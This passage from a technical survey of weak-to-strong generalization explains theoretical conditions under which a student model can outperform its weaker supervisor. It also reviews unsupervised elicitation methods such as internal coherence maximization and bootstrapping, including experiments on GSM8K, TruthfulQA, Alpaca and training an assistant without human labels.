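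To measure expansion, the team generated paraphrases with language models. For example, one review complained that watching a film was "an incredible burden". They removed "incredible" and had GPT-4 rewrite the complaint with "horrible", which turned a mislabelled review into a correctly labelled one. Searching every set a student could produce isn't feasible, so they trained five students on different subsets of the data and took the lowest expansion. The table shows the results on labelled reviews. The student's figures are the worst of the five runs.

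| True class | Supervisor's error | Expansion | Student's disagreement with labels | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The bound guaranteed an improvement on negative reviews but not on positive ones, and in the worst run the student improved only on the negative ones. On unlabelled negative reviews, the student's worst error rate was 16%, against a bound of 37%. On unlabelled positive reviews, it was 29%, against a bound of 33%. Both error rates were well below the 50% expected from guessing.

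The team gave the same labels to a second student, whose only input was the words in a review. It learned only the supervisor's two words, so it matched the supervisor on labelled reviews and marked every other review as negative. Its overall accuracy was 50.1%, compared with 81.8% for the SentenceBERT student. Yet when trained on true labels, the second student reached 84.9%. Its hypothesis class contained a good classifier, but its inductive bias did not favour that classifier when two words could explain the weak labels.

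This is encouraging evidence for the theory, but it has important limits. A model trained on true labels discarded paraphrases whose true answer seemed to have changed, so the test assumed part of what it was checking. The calculated bounds also leave out the robustness term. This probably doesn't change the conclusion for negative reviews, because at the measured expansion an improvement would still be guaranteed unless the student was non-robust at about a quarter of the reviews. The five trained students may also have missed a set with much lower expansion, and the experiment covers only one dataset and one rule.

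Lang and colleagues prove that expansion can in principle be estimated from a finite sample, but the sample needs true labels. Someone with only weak labels could not use this estimate to check whether the guarantee applies.

### Teaching through inputs the supervisor gets right

*From Linear to Nonlinear* proves a gain for small neural networks trained by gradient descent. Each input has three patches, like pieces of an image. Two contain signals related to the answer and one contains noise. Some signals are easy and others are hard. A hard signal appears with a positive or negative sign at random, so the supervisor, a linear network, cannot connect it with the answer and is right half the time on inputs that have only hard signals.

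The student has two layers and can represent a rule that makes no errors. It learns the hard signals from inputs that contain both easy and hard signals, because the supervisor can label those inputs correctly using the easy signal. The proof therefore requires a large enough share of such inputs, a condition the paper calls "essential to weak-to-strong generalization".

Suppose 20% of inputs have only hard signals, and the supervisor gets half of these and all the other inputs right. Its accuracy is 90%, and a student that has learned both kinds of signals scores 100%. If we reverse the truth on that 20%, the supervisor still scores 90% but the student drops to 80%. Adding more mixed inputs wouldn't help. The reversal breaks the assumption, built into the definition of the data, that a hard signal indicates the same answer with or without an easy one.

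### Nearly random labels and a nearly perfect student

Wu and Sahai (2025) prove in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* that labels barely better than coin flips can be enough to train an accurate student. Their supervisor and student are linear classifiers that fit their own training labels exactly. The supervisor learns from $n$ correct labels and then labels a larger set of inputs for the student. As $n$ and the number of features grow, the supervisor's accuracy falls towards 50%, while the student's rises towards 100% if the number of weak labels is in the right range.

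This student outperforms the supervisor because of how its features vary, even though it can represent the supervisor's rule exactly. A small group of prominent features vary much more than the rest, and the true answer is the sign of one feature in this group. Among the rules that fit every label, training finds the one with the smallest weights. This favours prominent features, because a small weight on one of them has a large effect on the student's answers. The student still fits the supervisor's mistakes, but it does so with tiny weights on a huge number of minor features, which hardly affect its answers to new questions. The supervisor does badly because the true feature is less prominent among its own features, and minor ones dominate its score.

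On a new input, the student's score is equivalent to $\lambda x + g$, where $x$ is the true feature and $g$ is independent noise, both scaled to have variance 1. Its accuracy is

$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(\lambda).$$

This is about 53% for $\lambda = 0.1$, 75% for $\lambda = 1$ and 97% for $\lambda = 10$. $\lambda$ tends to zero when there are too few weak labels and grows without limit when there are enough. In simulations that started from 50 correct labels, the student's accuracy rose gradually as the number of weak labels grew.

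Suppose instead that the true label is the sign of the part of the supervisor's score that comes from minor features. That part dominates the score, so the supervisor is right almost every time. The student has learned an unrelated feature, so it is right half the time. The labels and the student are the same as before, but the student does much worse than the supervisor because the target no longer aligns with a feature that is prominent to the student.

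Wu and Sahai call this alignment the "1-sparse assumption" and acknowledge that real targets rarely satisfy it exactly. Without it, they expect a student's accuracy to move between intermediate levels instead of jumping from chance to perfect. They also expect a student with enough labels to copy its supervisor if the supervisor's errors depend on features of intermediate prominence.

### A guarantee that survives a change of target

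*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about the average over many possible supervisors, such as models trained on different random samples. The result does not require the hypothesis class to be convex or to contain the truth.

For example, suppose supervisors are equally likely to answer 9 or 13 to a question whose true answer is 10. Their squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5. A student that always answers 11, the supervisors' average, has a squared error of 1. Its gain of 4 equals the average squared distance between the student and a supervisor.

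If the true answer is 20 instead, the supervisors' average squared error is 85 and the student's is 81, so the gain is still 4. This holds for any true answer, because the squared error of an average is never more than the average of the squared errors.

The two-world argument still holds, because it concerns one fixed set of labels. If the actual supervisor answers 13 and the truth is 20, the student does worse, with a squared error of 81 compared with the supervisor's 49. The theorem also gives no gain when there is only one possible supervisor, since the average is then that supervisor's own answer. The reasoning doesn't extend to accuracy on yes-or-no questions either, because taking the majority answer lowers accuracy if each supervisor is usually wrong.

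Instead of convexity, the proof assumes that the student's predictions match the average prediction of all the supervisors that could have led to this student. The student can't determine that average from one supervisor's labels, so it needs an inductive bias that brings its predictions into line with the average. Xu and colleagues show how this can happen in ridge regression. The supervisors' weights scatter around an average so small that it hardly affects their predictions, and the penalty on large weights keeps the student's predictions close to zero by default too. The guarantee would still hold if the target changed, but not if the average of the supervisors' weights were far from zero.

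This is a counterexample to the strong version of the claim, at least for gains averaged over supervisors and measured by squared error. The student's bias suits the supervisors and need not favour the target concept. The modest version still holds, because the guarantee assumes something about the student's bias.

This kind of averaging was probably not the main reason students improved in Xu and colleagues' experiments on Amazon reviews. They split the students' errors into variance, which differs between training runs, and bias, which remains after averaging over runs. Bias was much larger than variance, and larger students did better mainly by reducing it. A student that matched the average supervisor would keep the supervisors' bias. Xu and colleagues suggest that a fuller explanation will have to cover how pretraining shapes a model's inductive biases.

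### Are these conditions necessary?

Each of these conditions, together with the theorem's other assumptions, is sufficient for a gain in its own setting, but nobody has shown that any of them is necessary in its exact form. The two-question example shows why they might not be. The basic theorem requires the truth to lie on the axis, but the student gains whenever $h$ is below one half. Somerstep and colleagues' assumption that the truth lies in the convex hull of the student's pretrained concepts might not be necessary either.

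Wu and Sahai come closest to proving necessity. Their heuristic calculation suggests that, in their model, a student's accuracy can approach 100% only if the target aligns almost entirely with one prominent feature. But a student could beat its supervisor without meeting this condition.

On yes-or-no questions, a student outperforms its supervisor exactly when the supervisor is wrong in most of the cases where the two disagree. This condition only restates what a gain is, so it cannot explain one. The assumptions of expansion and of alignment with prominent features are more informative because they give reasons to expect the condition to hold.

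The no-free-lunch argument shows that a guarantee for a fixed set of labels needs some such condition, but it doesn't show which one. A pretrained student that fails all the known conditions could still beat its supervisor, because it might satisfy one that nobody has formulated yet.

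## Can a student no more capable than its supervisor still improve on it?

It can. In one recent result, a student with the same hypothesis class and training rule as its supervisor still makes smaller errors on average. This is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that a student's gains always come from a better inductive bias, because a student so similar to its supervisor doesn't seem to have one.

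The results in this area concern numerical answers and squared error. They depend on a distinction between two sources of error.

### Bias and variance

Imagine training many copies of a supervisor, each on a different random sample of labelled data. *Bias* is the error in the copies' average answer. *Variance* is the average squared distance between one copy's answer and that average. Together they make up the expected squared error:

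$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\text{answer} - \text{truth})^2\right] = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias comes from what a learner can't represent or misses in every run. A supervisor that misses sarcasm will miss it whichever reviews it learned from. Variance comes from which examples happen to be in the training sample. One copy of the supervisor might see several negative reviews that mention popcorn, and learn to treat any mention of popcorn as negative.

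A student can reduce variance without having more information about the task than its supervisor has. Suppose the truth is a number $\theta$, and the supervisor's estimate is right on average with a variance of 1, so its expected squared error is 1. A student that halves every estimate has a squared bias of $\theta^2/4$ and a variance of $1/4$. If $\theta = 1$, the student's expected squared error is 0.5, half the supervisor's. If $\theta = 3$, it is 2.5. Halving is a form of *shrinkage*, and it helps only if $\theta^2$ is below 3, so it relies on the assumption that the truth is close to zero.

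### Correcting a supervisor that fits its data too closely

Moniri and Hassani study this bet in ridge regression. Their supervisor learns from noisy true labels, their student learns from the supervisor's labels on fresh inputs, and each has its own penalty on large coefficients. They average over targets whose coefficients vary randomly around zero. With the targets scaled to have variance 1 and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the best penalty for the supervisor is

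$$\lambda^* = \sigma^2 \times \frac{\text{number of features}}{\text{number of true labels}}.$$

A student can often improve on its supervisor by adding a penalty of its own if the supervisor's penalty is below $\lambda^*$, but never if the supervisor's penalty is at or above $\lambda^*$.

In the halving example, suppose the true numbers vary around zero with a variance of 1. The raw estimates have an expected error of 1, and halving them reduces it to 0.5, the lowest any fixed shrinkage can reach. Halving them again raises it to 0.625. A student that halves its supervisor's answers therefore improves on a supervisor that reports raw estimates but does worse than one that has already halved them.

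Whether the student improves on its supervisor also depends on the student's own penalty. If the student has more weak labels than features, any sufficiently small penalty lets it improve. If it has fewer, it has already lost some of the supervisor's signal, and it improves only for an intermediate range of penalties, or not at all.

There is a more general reason why a student can't improve on a well-tuned supervisor. Suppose the supervisor answers every question with the expected value of the true answer given its training data, computed from the correct prior. No other answer based on those data has a lower expected squared error. The student has only the supervisor's labels and some fresh inputs. If those inputs carry no information about the target, the student can't do better on average. It can gain only if the supervisor didn't make the best use of its own data.

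### The same model and the same training rule

In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) remove the penalties. Both of their models use *ridgeless* regression. When several linear functions fit all the labels exactly, this method picks the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

1. The supervisor fits $n$ noisy true labels. It has $p$ coefficients, where $p$ is larger than $n$, so it can fit the noise exactly.
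2. The supervisor labels $m$ fresh inputs.
3. The student starts from nothing and fits those labels by the same rule, to full convergence.

If $m$ is at least $p$, the weak labels determine every coefficient and the student copies its supervisor exactly. If $m$ is smaller, many functions fit the labels, and the student picks the one with the smallest coefficients. Its coefficients are then the supervisor's, projected onto the space spanned by the student's $m$ inputs. On average, the student keeps a larger share of the supervisor's coefficients on features that vary a lot than on those that vary little, and the shares add up to $m$ across all features.

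A small case shows what this can do. Suppose there are two independent, normally distributed features, $x_1$ with variance 4 and $x_2$ with variance 1, and the student receives a single weak label. It keeps two thirds of the coefficient on $x_1$ and one third of the coefficient on $x_2$, on average. Let the supervisor's rule be $x_1 + 3x_2$. If the truth is $x_1$, the supervisor's mean squared error is 9, and the student's is 7 when averaged over the input it happens to see. (Always answering zero would give an error of 4, so this is a very poor supervisor, but the student also beats supervisors of this form with errors down to 3.)

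If the truth is $x_1 + 6x_2$, the supervisor's error is still 9. The student receives the same label and learns the same function as before, but its error is now 31.

Zeinalpour and Najafi's main results are for many features, where the $k$th feature has variance $k^{-\alpha}$, so the variances fall off faster when $\alpha$ is larger. They simulated 400 features and a supervisor with 200 true labels.

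| $\alpha$ | Variance of label noise | Numbers of weak labels at which the student improved |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | above about 17 and below 400 |
| 1.8 | 2 | any number below 400 |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | above about 38 and below 400 |
| 2.2 | 2 | 1 or 2, and from about 30 to just below 400 |

With too few weak labels, the student loses too much of the signal, and with 400 it reproduces all of the supervisor's noise. The last row has two separate ranges because heavy noise can concentrate the supervisor's error on a few prominent features. The student then does better than its supervisor if it keeps either almost nothing or a good deal.

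Their theorem applies in the limit where the number of features grows and the number of weak labels stays a fixed fraction of it. If $\alpha$ is between 1 and 2, the student improves on the supervisor at every fraction below one. If $\alpha$ is between 2 and about 2.41, it improves only above a critical fraction, which is about 8% for the $\alpha = 2.2$ simulations. Zeinalpour and Najafi call the limited supply of weak labels an *active bottleneck* because it filters out some of the supervisor's error but leaves enough signal. They also cite language-model experiments by Busbridge and colleagues in which the student eventually lost its advantage when given too many teacher-labelled examples.

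The variances must differ between features. If all features varied equally, the student would shrink signal and error in the same proportion, and could improve only on a supervisor worse than one that always answers zero.

Equal capacity is not always enough, however. In a second model by Zeinalpour and Najafi, the supervisor has unlimited noiseless labels but can use only a limited number of random combinations of the features. A student with its own random combinations can improve on the supervisor only if it has more of them.

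### Students that stop early

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies students much larger than their supervisors, but size alone doesn't produce the gain. The networks compute a fixed set of random features and learn only how to weight them. The supervisor has few features and the best possible weights for them. The student has a huge number of features and trains on the supervisor's answers to unlimited fresh inputs. If it trains to convergence, it copies the supervisor exactly, so it has to stop early to do better.

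Stopping early helps because the student learns some patterns faster than others. By time $t$, it has learned a fraction $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$ of a pattern whose learning speed is $\lambda$. At time 5, it has learned 99% of a pattern with speed 1 and only 5% of a pattern with speed 0.01. The supervisor can't match the truth exactly with its few features, so its best fit includes small amounts of many unrelated patterns. The student learns most of these slowly and stops before it has learned them.

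The proof requires the target function to consist entirely of patterns that the student learns faster. Medvedev and colleagues describe this as assuming that the student's features give a rule that "correctly captures the prior of the target function".

Under this assumption, the student's error can be roughly the square of the supervisor's in one type of network. In simulations of another type, a student with 16,384 features learned from supervisors with 16 to 256 features. Its error at the best stopping time was about $1.18\,L^{1.85}$, where $L$ is the supervisor's error. By this fit, if the supervisor's error is 0.1, the student's is about 0.017.

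Medvedev and colleagues also prove a limit on the gain. If we scale errors so that always answering zero has an error of 1, then for any stopping time

$$L_{\text{student}} \ge \tfrac{3}{4}\,L_{\text{supervisor}}^2.$$

A slightly tighter form of the bound gives a minimum student error of 0.009 when the supervisor's error is 0.1, 0.19 when it is 0.5, and 0.65 when it is 0.9, so a student can't master a task if its supervisor has barely learned it.

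A weaker limit has a short proof. Measure the size of a function by its root mean square, so that the truth has size 1. The best supervisor with a given set of features is a projection of the truth, so by Pythagoras' theorem its size is $\sqrt{1 - L_{\text{supervisor}}}$. A student that starts at zero and stops early never grows larger than its supervisor. Its distance from the truth is therefore at least $1 - \sqrt{1 - L_{\text{supervisor}}}$, and

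$$L_{\text{student}} \ge \left(1 - \sqrt{1 - L_{\text{supervisor}}}\right)^2 \ge \tfrac{1}{4}\,L_{\text{supervisor}}^2.$$

A second student trained on the first is no larger either, so this limit also holds for a chain of students of any length.

These limits apply to squared error and to this type of network. They don't limit accuracy on yes-or-no questions. A student whose answers all had the right sign but a tenth of the right size would have a squared error of 0.81 and still classify everything correctly.

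### Errors that the student can't remove

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) tracks the student's bias and variance as it trains. Variance here is the part of the student's error that depends on which random features its supervisor received. At the start the student has learned almost nothing, so its bias is large and its variance small. As training continues, the bias falls and the variance rises, until the student has copied the supervisor. The best stopping time is somewhere between the start and that point.

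Their targets are functions on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, built from patterns called spherical harmonics. Patterns of higher degree change more rapidly across the sphere. A supervisor with $d^3$ features can learn a pattern of degree two but not one of degree four. If the target is a single degree-two pattern, the supervisor's error is of order $1/d$, and the student's is of order $1/d^2$ if training stops at the right time. Up to constants, the student's error is the square of the supervisor's, which is the smallest that Medvedev and colleagues' limit allows.

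If a degree-four pattern makes up about $1/d$ of the target's variance, the supervisor's error is still of order $1/d$, but so is the student's, no matter when its training stops. Oliveira and Paquette conclude that the student "cannot recover what the teacher could not represent". Their student is infinitely wide and could easily represent the missing pattern, but the labels contain almost no trace of it and nothing in the student's prior favours adding it. By contrast, Moniri and Hassani analyse a pretrained student that learns an easy part of the target from its supervisor and already has the hard part from pretraining.

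The right stopping time also depends on the target. With $d^5$ features the supervisor can learn both patterns. But if the degree-four pattern is faint enough, by the time the student has learned it, the student is also copying errors that it should have avoided. In Oliveira and Paquette's example, the student's lowest error is then the supervisor's to the power $5/3$ instead of 2. Choosing a good stopping time therefore takes some knowledge of the target. (These results rest on an approximation that matches simulations closely but that nobody has yet proved for this two-stage training.)

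### How the gain grows with data

A *scaling law* describes how quickly error falls as the amount of data grows. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the scaling laws of a supervisor and its student, each with its own number of features and penalty. It assumes that the importance of the features and the target's coefficients both fall off as power laws.

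No student can improve the scaling law of a supervisor whose tuning is already optimal. But if the tuning is not optimal and noise in the true labels dominates the supervisor's error, a suitable student always can. For example, suppose the importance of the $k$th feature falls as $k^{-1.5}$ and the target's squared coefficients fall as $k^{-2.5}$. A supervisor with a very small penalty may fit so much noise that its error never falls, however many true labels it receives. A well-tuned student's error can still fall as $n^{-0.6}$, where $n$ is the number of the supervisor's true labels, provided that the number of weak labels grows too. At that rate, ten times as much data cuts the student's error to about a quarter.

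In all these cases, the scaling law improves only if the student keeps fewer directions than its supervisor, so the student is the simpler model in this respect.

Wu and colleagues find that a student can sometimes reduce its supervisor's bias as well, even if the supervisor learned from noiseless labels. The student must have more features than its supervisor, and the target must be concentrated enough on the important ones. This result seems to conflict with Oliveira and Paquette's conclusion because the two papers define bias differently. Wu and colleagues count only the effect of label noise as variance, so their bias includes the effect of which random features the supervisor happened to receive. Oliveira and Paquette count that effect as variance. Under either definition, the student can remove the effect of an unlucky draw of features.

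### What supplies the gain?

Fresh inputs are essential to the student's improvement. In Zeinalpour and Najafi's first model, a student trained on the supervisor's original inputs would reproduce the supervisor exactly, because it would fit the same labels with the same rule.

Dong, in *Understanding Post-training through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, gives a formula for how much fresh inputs can help. Suppose the supervisor's answers depend on $d_w$ directions in its features and the student's on $d_s$ directions, with an overlap of $d_o$. With $N$ fresh inputs and no penalties,

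$$\frac{\text{student's variance}}{\text{supervisor's variance}} = \frac{d_o + \frac{d_s}{N}(d_w - d_o)}{d_w}.$$

The student inherits all the supervisor's noise in the directions they share. Noise in the supervisor's other directions acts like independent label errors and averages out. If $d_w = 100$, $d_s = 50$ and $d_o = 10$, the student has 19% of the supervisor's variance with 500 inputs and 10.9% with 5,000. If the two models use the same directions, their variances are equal and fresh inputs don't help. The formula covers only variance, so it implies a gain only if the student's directions are good enough to keep its bias small.

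These results can be read as counterexamples to the strong version of the claim. The gain comes from averaging over fresh inputs and from shrinkage, which any statistician could apply without knowing anything about the task. In the active-bottleneck model, the student even has the same bias toward small coefficients as its supervisor, so it would be odd to credit the improvement to special knowledge in the student.

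But shrinkage and averaging help only with some truths. An identity from Li and Cai makes this clear. Let $g$ be the supervisor's answer to a question, $s$ the student's answer and $f$ the truth. Then

$$\text{gain} = \mathbb{E}[g^2] - \mathbb{E}[s^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[f\,(g - s)].$$

Measuring the first two terms doesn't require the true answers. The last term depends on how much the truth overlaps with $g - s$, the part of the supervisor's answers that the student has dropped. In the two-feature example, the student mostly drops the supervisor's use of $x_2$, which helps if the truth doesn't involve $x_2$ but does great harm if the truth is $x_1 + 6x_2$. Because the last term is a single average, we could estimate it from a sample of true labels, but not from any number of unlabelled inputs.

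Each of these procedures determines what the student tends to drop. Ridgeless regression on few inputs mostly drops features that vary little, and early stopping drops patterns that the student learns slowly. The student can improve on its supervisor only if the correct answers depend mainly on what it keeps. Similarly, majority voting within groups can help only if the items in a group share an answer.

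Fresh inputs show which features vary but not which ones matter for the answers. In photographs of birds, brightness varies a lot between pictures, but identifying the species may depend on a small mark on the beak. If the student's prior treats the target as independent of the inputs, then by Bayes' rule its probabilities for the possible targets stay the same however many inputs it sees. Inputs are informative about the target only under an assumption that connects the two. Ridgeless regression in effect assumes that answers depend mainly on the features that vary most, and the expansion condition assumes that paraphrases usually have the same answer.

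The first of these is an assumption, because the student's answers depend on the choice of units, which has nothing to do with the truth. Suppose we record $x_2$ in units ten times smaller, so that all its values are ten times larger. The true relationship and the supervisor's answers stay the same. But $x_2$ now has a variance of 100, and the student keeps five sixths of the supervisor's coefficient on it instead of one third.

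Zeinalpour and Najafi's guarantee relies on the same assumption. They average over targets whose coefficients all have the same expected size. For a typical target of this kind, features that vary more have a larger effect on the answers, so keeping those features is likely to help. The guarantee doesn't cover each target separately.

I think the second reading is right that all of these gains depend on inductive bias. But the first reading shows a mistake in the strong version, because the student doesn't need a better bias than its supervisor. The supervisor in the active-bottleneck model also prefers small coefficients, but it fits its noisy labels exactly, so this preference has too little influence on what it learns. The student applies the same preference again. As with majority voting, the student also doesn't have to favour the target concept in advance. The modest version is unaffected,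 because each guarantee still assumes something about the target.

Removing variance also can't explain every gain, since the larger students in Xu and colleagues' experiments did better mainly by reducing bias. Those students needed some other advantage, such as the capacity to learn patterns the supervisor had missed, or knowledge from pretraining.

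## Can a language model do as well with no labels at all?

If a student's accuracy comes mostly from its prior, removing the supervisor should lower that accuracy only slightly. Researchers have tested this by having pretrained language models label a training set themselves and then training the models on those labels. On several tasks, the models became about as accurate as when trained on true labels.

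Collin Burns and three co-authors introduced the precursor of this work, *contrast-consistent search*, in 2022. It looks for knowledge in a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads. The method appends "Yes" to one copy of a question about whether a claim is true and "No" to another. It then searches for a linear function of the activations that gives the two copies confident and opposite scores. A function that tracks truth would do this, but so would many that track something else. The method also does not determine which end of the scale means "true".

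### Searching for labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a further requirement. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can also predict from one another. It gives a labelled set $D$ the score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_{i} \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) \; - \; I(D).$$

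The sum measures *mutual predictability*. For each example $x_i$, the prompt contains all the other examples with their labels, and the sum adds the log probability that the model gives to the label $y_i$. The sum is high if the labels all seem to follow one concept that the model recognizes. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem that are both marked correct. $\alpha$, initially 50, sets the balance between the two terms.

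Mutual predictability alone can give useless labels a high score. Suppose 100 statements form 50 mirrored pairs, each made up of "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". If every label is "True", the model might predict each one from the others with probability 0.99, for a total log probability of about −1. It might predict correct labels with probability 0.9, for a total of about −10.5. The all-true labels also get a higher full score than the correct ones, about −150 compared with −527, because the 50 contradictory pairs subtract only 100 points (the formula counts each pair twice). Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score left many contradictions, so ICM also repairs them directly.

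The search goes as follows.

1. ICM gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks an example, which may already have a label. It favours unlabelled examples that have a logical connection to labelled ones.
3. The model chooses the more probable label for this example, given all the other current labels.
4. If the new label contradicts another, ICM tries every consistent pair of labels for the two examples and keeps the pair with the highest score.
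5. ICM keeps the change if the total score has risen. If the score has fallen by $\Delta$, ICM keeps the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ shrinks as the search goes on.

At the first step, the search has a 61% chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 5. After a thousand steps, the chance is about 2%, so the search can explore early on and settles later. It took two to four steps per example. The team then fine-tuned the same pretrained model on the labels from the search and tested it on new questions.

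The consistency rule doesn't determine which way round the labels should go. In the mirrored pairs, reversing every label leaves the set just as consistent. The model distinguishes the two versions by its understanding of the words. Wen and colleagues give two example statements, that honesty is more harmless than lying and that writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests. A pretrained model assigns "True" a higher probability than "False" for both. This may also be why accuracy on one task fell only moderately when ICM started with all its labels wrong.

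### How accurate are the resulting models?

Wen and colleagues used pretrained Llama 3.1 models with no further training, and between 2,000 and 2,600 unlabelled examples for each of three main tasks. The first task was to judge whether a solution to a school maths problem from the GSM8K dataset was correct. The second was to judge answers to questions from TruthfulQA, and the third was to pick the more helpful and harmless of two replies to a request from the Alpaca dataset. In a further task, the model was given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to identify the man's.

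The table gives accuracy on new questions after fine-tuning. The last two columns are for models trained on labels from GPT-4o, a commercial chatbot model, and for contrast-consistent search.

| Task | ICM, no labels | True labels | Crowd labels | GPT-4o's labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 63.0% |
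| Alpaca | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | – | 77.0% | – |

With no examples in the prompt, the same models scored about 48% on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca. On GSM8K, ICM closed about 96% of the gap between that score and the score from training on true labels, and on TruthfulQA it closed about 97%. On TruthfulQA, an 8-billion-parameter model did moderately worse with ICM than with true labels, while the 70-billion-parameter model did nearly as well. This difference is expected if the method depends on what the model already knows.

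The team distrusted these results at first, so they deleted the labels from a copy of the data and repeated the experiment on it. One member also reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model.

They also tested whether other labels of the same accuracy would work as well, by randomly flipping true labels until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. In prompts, ICM's labels worked substantially better. The model itself is the supervisor here, which probably explains why this result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that students cope well with random errors and badly with systematic ones. The model's errors are likely to fall on questions it would have got wrong anyway, so repeating them does little harm, whereas random flips also spoil examples it would have got right.

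In the Alpaca result, the "truth" is the majority opinion of four people, while each crowd label in the training set is one person's opinion. ICM predicted what most people would say better than a model trained on individual people's answers did, but it did not discover a fact about helpfulness that people had missed.

The author-gender task has correct answers, but people are bad at finding them. Five annotators averaged 60% on a sample of test pairs and 53.8% on the 48 pairs they labelled as training examples. When Wen and colleagues put those human labels in the model's prompt, it did clearly worse than with ICM's labels. Using weak human labels was therefore worse than using no human labels on this task, although 48 labels that are barely better than chance make a very poor supervisor.

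### An assistant trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues then tried the method on a much larger problem, training a chatbot from the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet. Thousands of real conversations are too long to fit in one prompt, so they changed how ICM predicts each label. They split the examples into groups, fine-tuned a model on all the groups but one, and used it to relabel the remaining group. Where labels conflicted, they kept the one the model was most confident about and changed the others to agree.

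This produced labels for 5,000 pairs of replies. The only description of the goal was that one reply was "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than the other. The team trained one reward model on these labels and another on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products. They used each reward model to train an assistant by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards replies that score well. A separate reward model, built for Claude 4 Opus, graded both assistants.

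On average, the assistant trained without human labels scored as well as the one trained with them. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. The team suspects that the human labels were better on tasks with clear right and wrong answers.

In direct tests of the reward models, ICM with 5,000 unlabelled pairs beat training on 512 human labels, by 15.2% for the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and 6% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Compared with training on 5,000 human labels, ICM was still slightly ahead for Haiku but fell behind for Sonnet. On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models scored close to chance, but Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

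The stronger model made better use of human labels, whereas it should have needed them less if a better prior simply made labels less necessary. An earlier announcement of *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, covered an assistant based on Haiku, which outperformed its human-supervised counterpart. With Sonnet, the two assistants performed equally well.

### Random labels and the model's own guesses

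ICM combines several components, but most of its success doesn't require the full search. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) tested simpler methods on the same datasets.

The simplest method puts a few examples in the prompt and labels half of them "True" and half "False" at random, so the labels carry no information about the truth. These examples still recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example brought the model within one percentage point of its performance with correct labels. The examples seem to help by showing the model the kind of question and the form the answer should take.

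Random labels weren't always enough. On GSM8K, accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels and rose to about 68% with true ones. On the author-gender task, the model did worse with random labels than with no examples.

*Bootstrapping* closes most of the remaining gap. The model first answers some questions with no examples in its prompt. Eight of those answers then serve as examples while it labels a new batch, and 128 answers from that batch go into the final prompt. Shrivastava and colleagues removed contradictions between rounds. For example, on each maths problem they marked the model's most confident solution as correct, along with any others that reached the same number, and marked the rest as wrong. Bootstrapping with this step recovered 83% to 100% of the gap. Repeated fine-tuning on such labels recovered 91% to 99% of the gap between the untrained model and one trained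 on true labels. Choosing only the model's most confident answers as examples added little.

Bootstrapping, the simpler method, also needs much less compute than ICM. Each time ICM evaluates a label, it recalculates the probabilities of all the labels found so far, so the work grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling 256 examples takes at least 33,000 runs of the model, and 1,000 examples take at least 500,000. On Shrivastava and colleagues' hardware, ICM needed hours to label 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter model, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes bootstrapped labels as similar in accuracy to ICM's while requiring much less compute, but it also reports that no label-free method held up on harder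 datasets.

Shrivastava and colleagues raise some doubts about the original results:

- They could not reproduce ICM's accuracy with the published code, although the original team confirmed their settings. On Alpaca, the labels reached about 75% accuracy and then collapsed to about 46%.
- On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule used the true answers. It required all answers with the same truth value to get the same label. If four answers name four different cities as the largest of some kind, they can't all be right, so a model told that they stand or fall together can mark all four as false.
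- On the author-gender task, they measured about 75% with no examples and 78% with true labels, so there was little left for any method to gain.

The leak on TruthfulQA probably doesn't explain most of ICM's success there, since Wen and colleagues got only moderately worse results without the consistency rule. The trouble with reproducing ICM matters less for judging what the prior can do, because much simpler methods reach similar accuracy.

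### Why should labels that fit together be true?

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of how a model can raise its accuracy by reusing its own guesses, even though these add no information about the truth. They consider a complete set of answers $\pi$, with one answer $\pi(s_n)$ for each question $s_n$, and define its *coherence* as

$$\chi(\pi) = \sum_{n} \log_2 P\big(\pi(s_n) \mid \pi(s_1), \dots, \pi(s_{n-1})\big).$$

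Each term is the log probability the model gives to an answer after seeing the earlier questions and their answers. Their sum is the log of the joint probability of the whole set.

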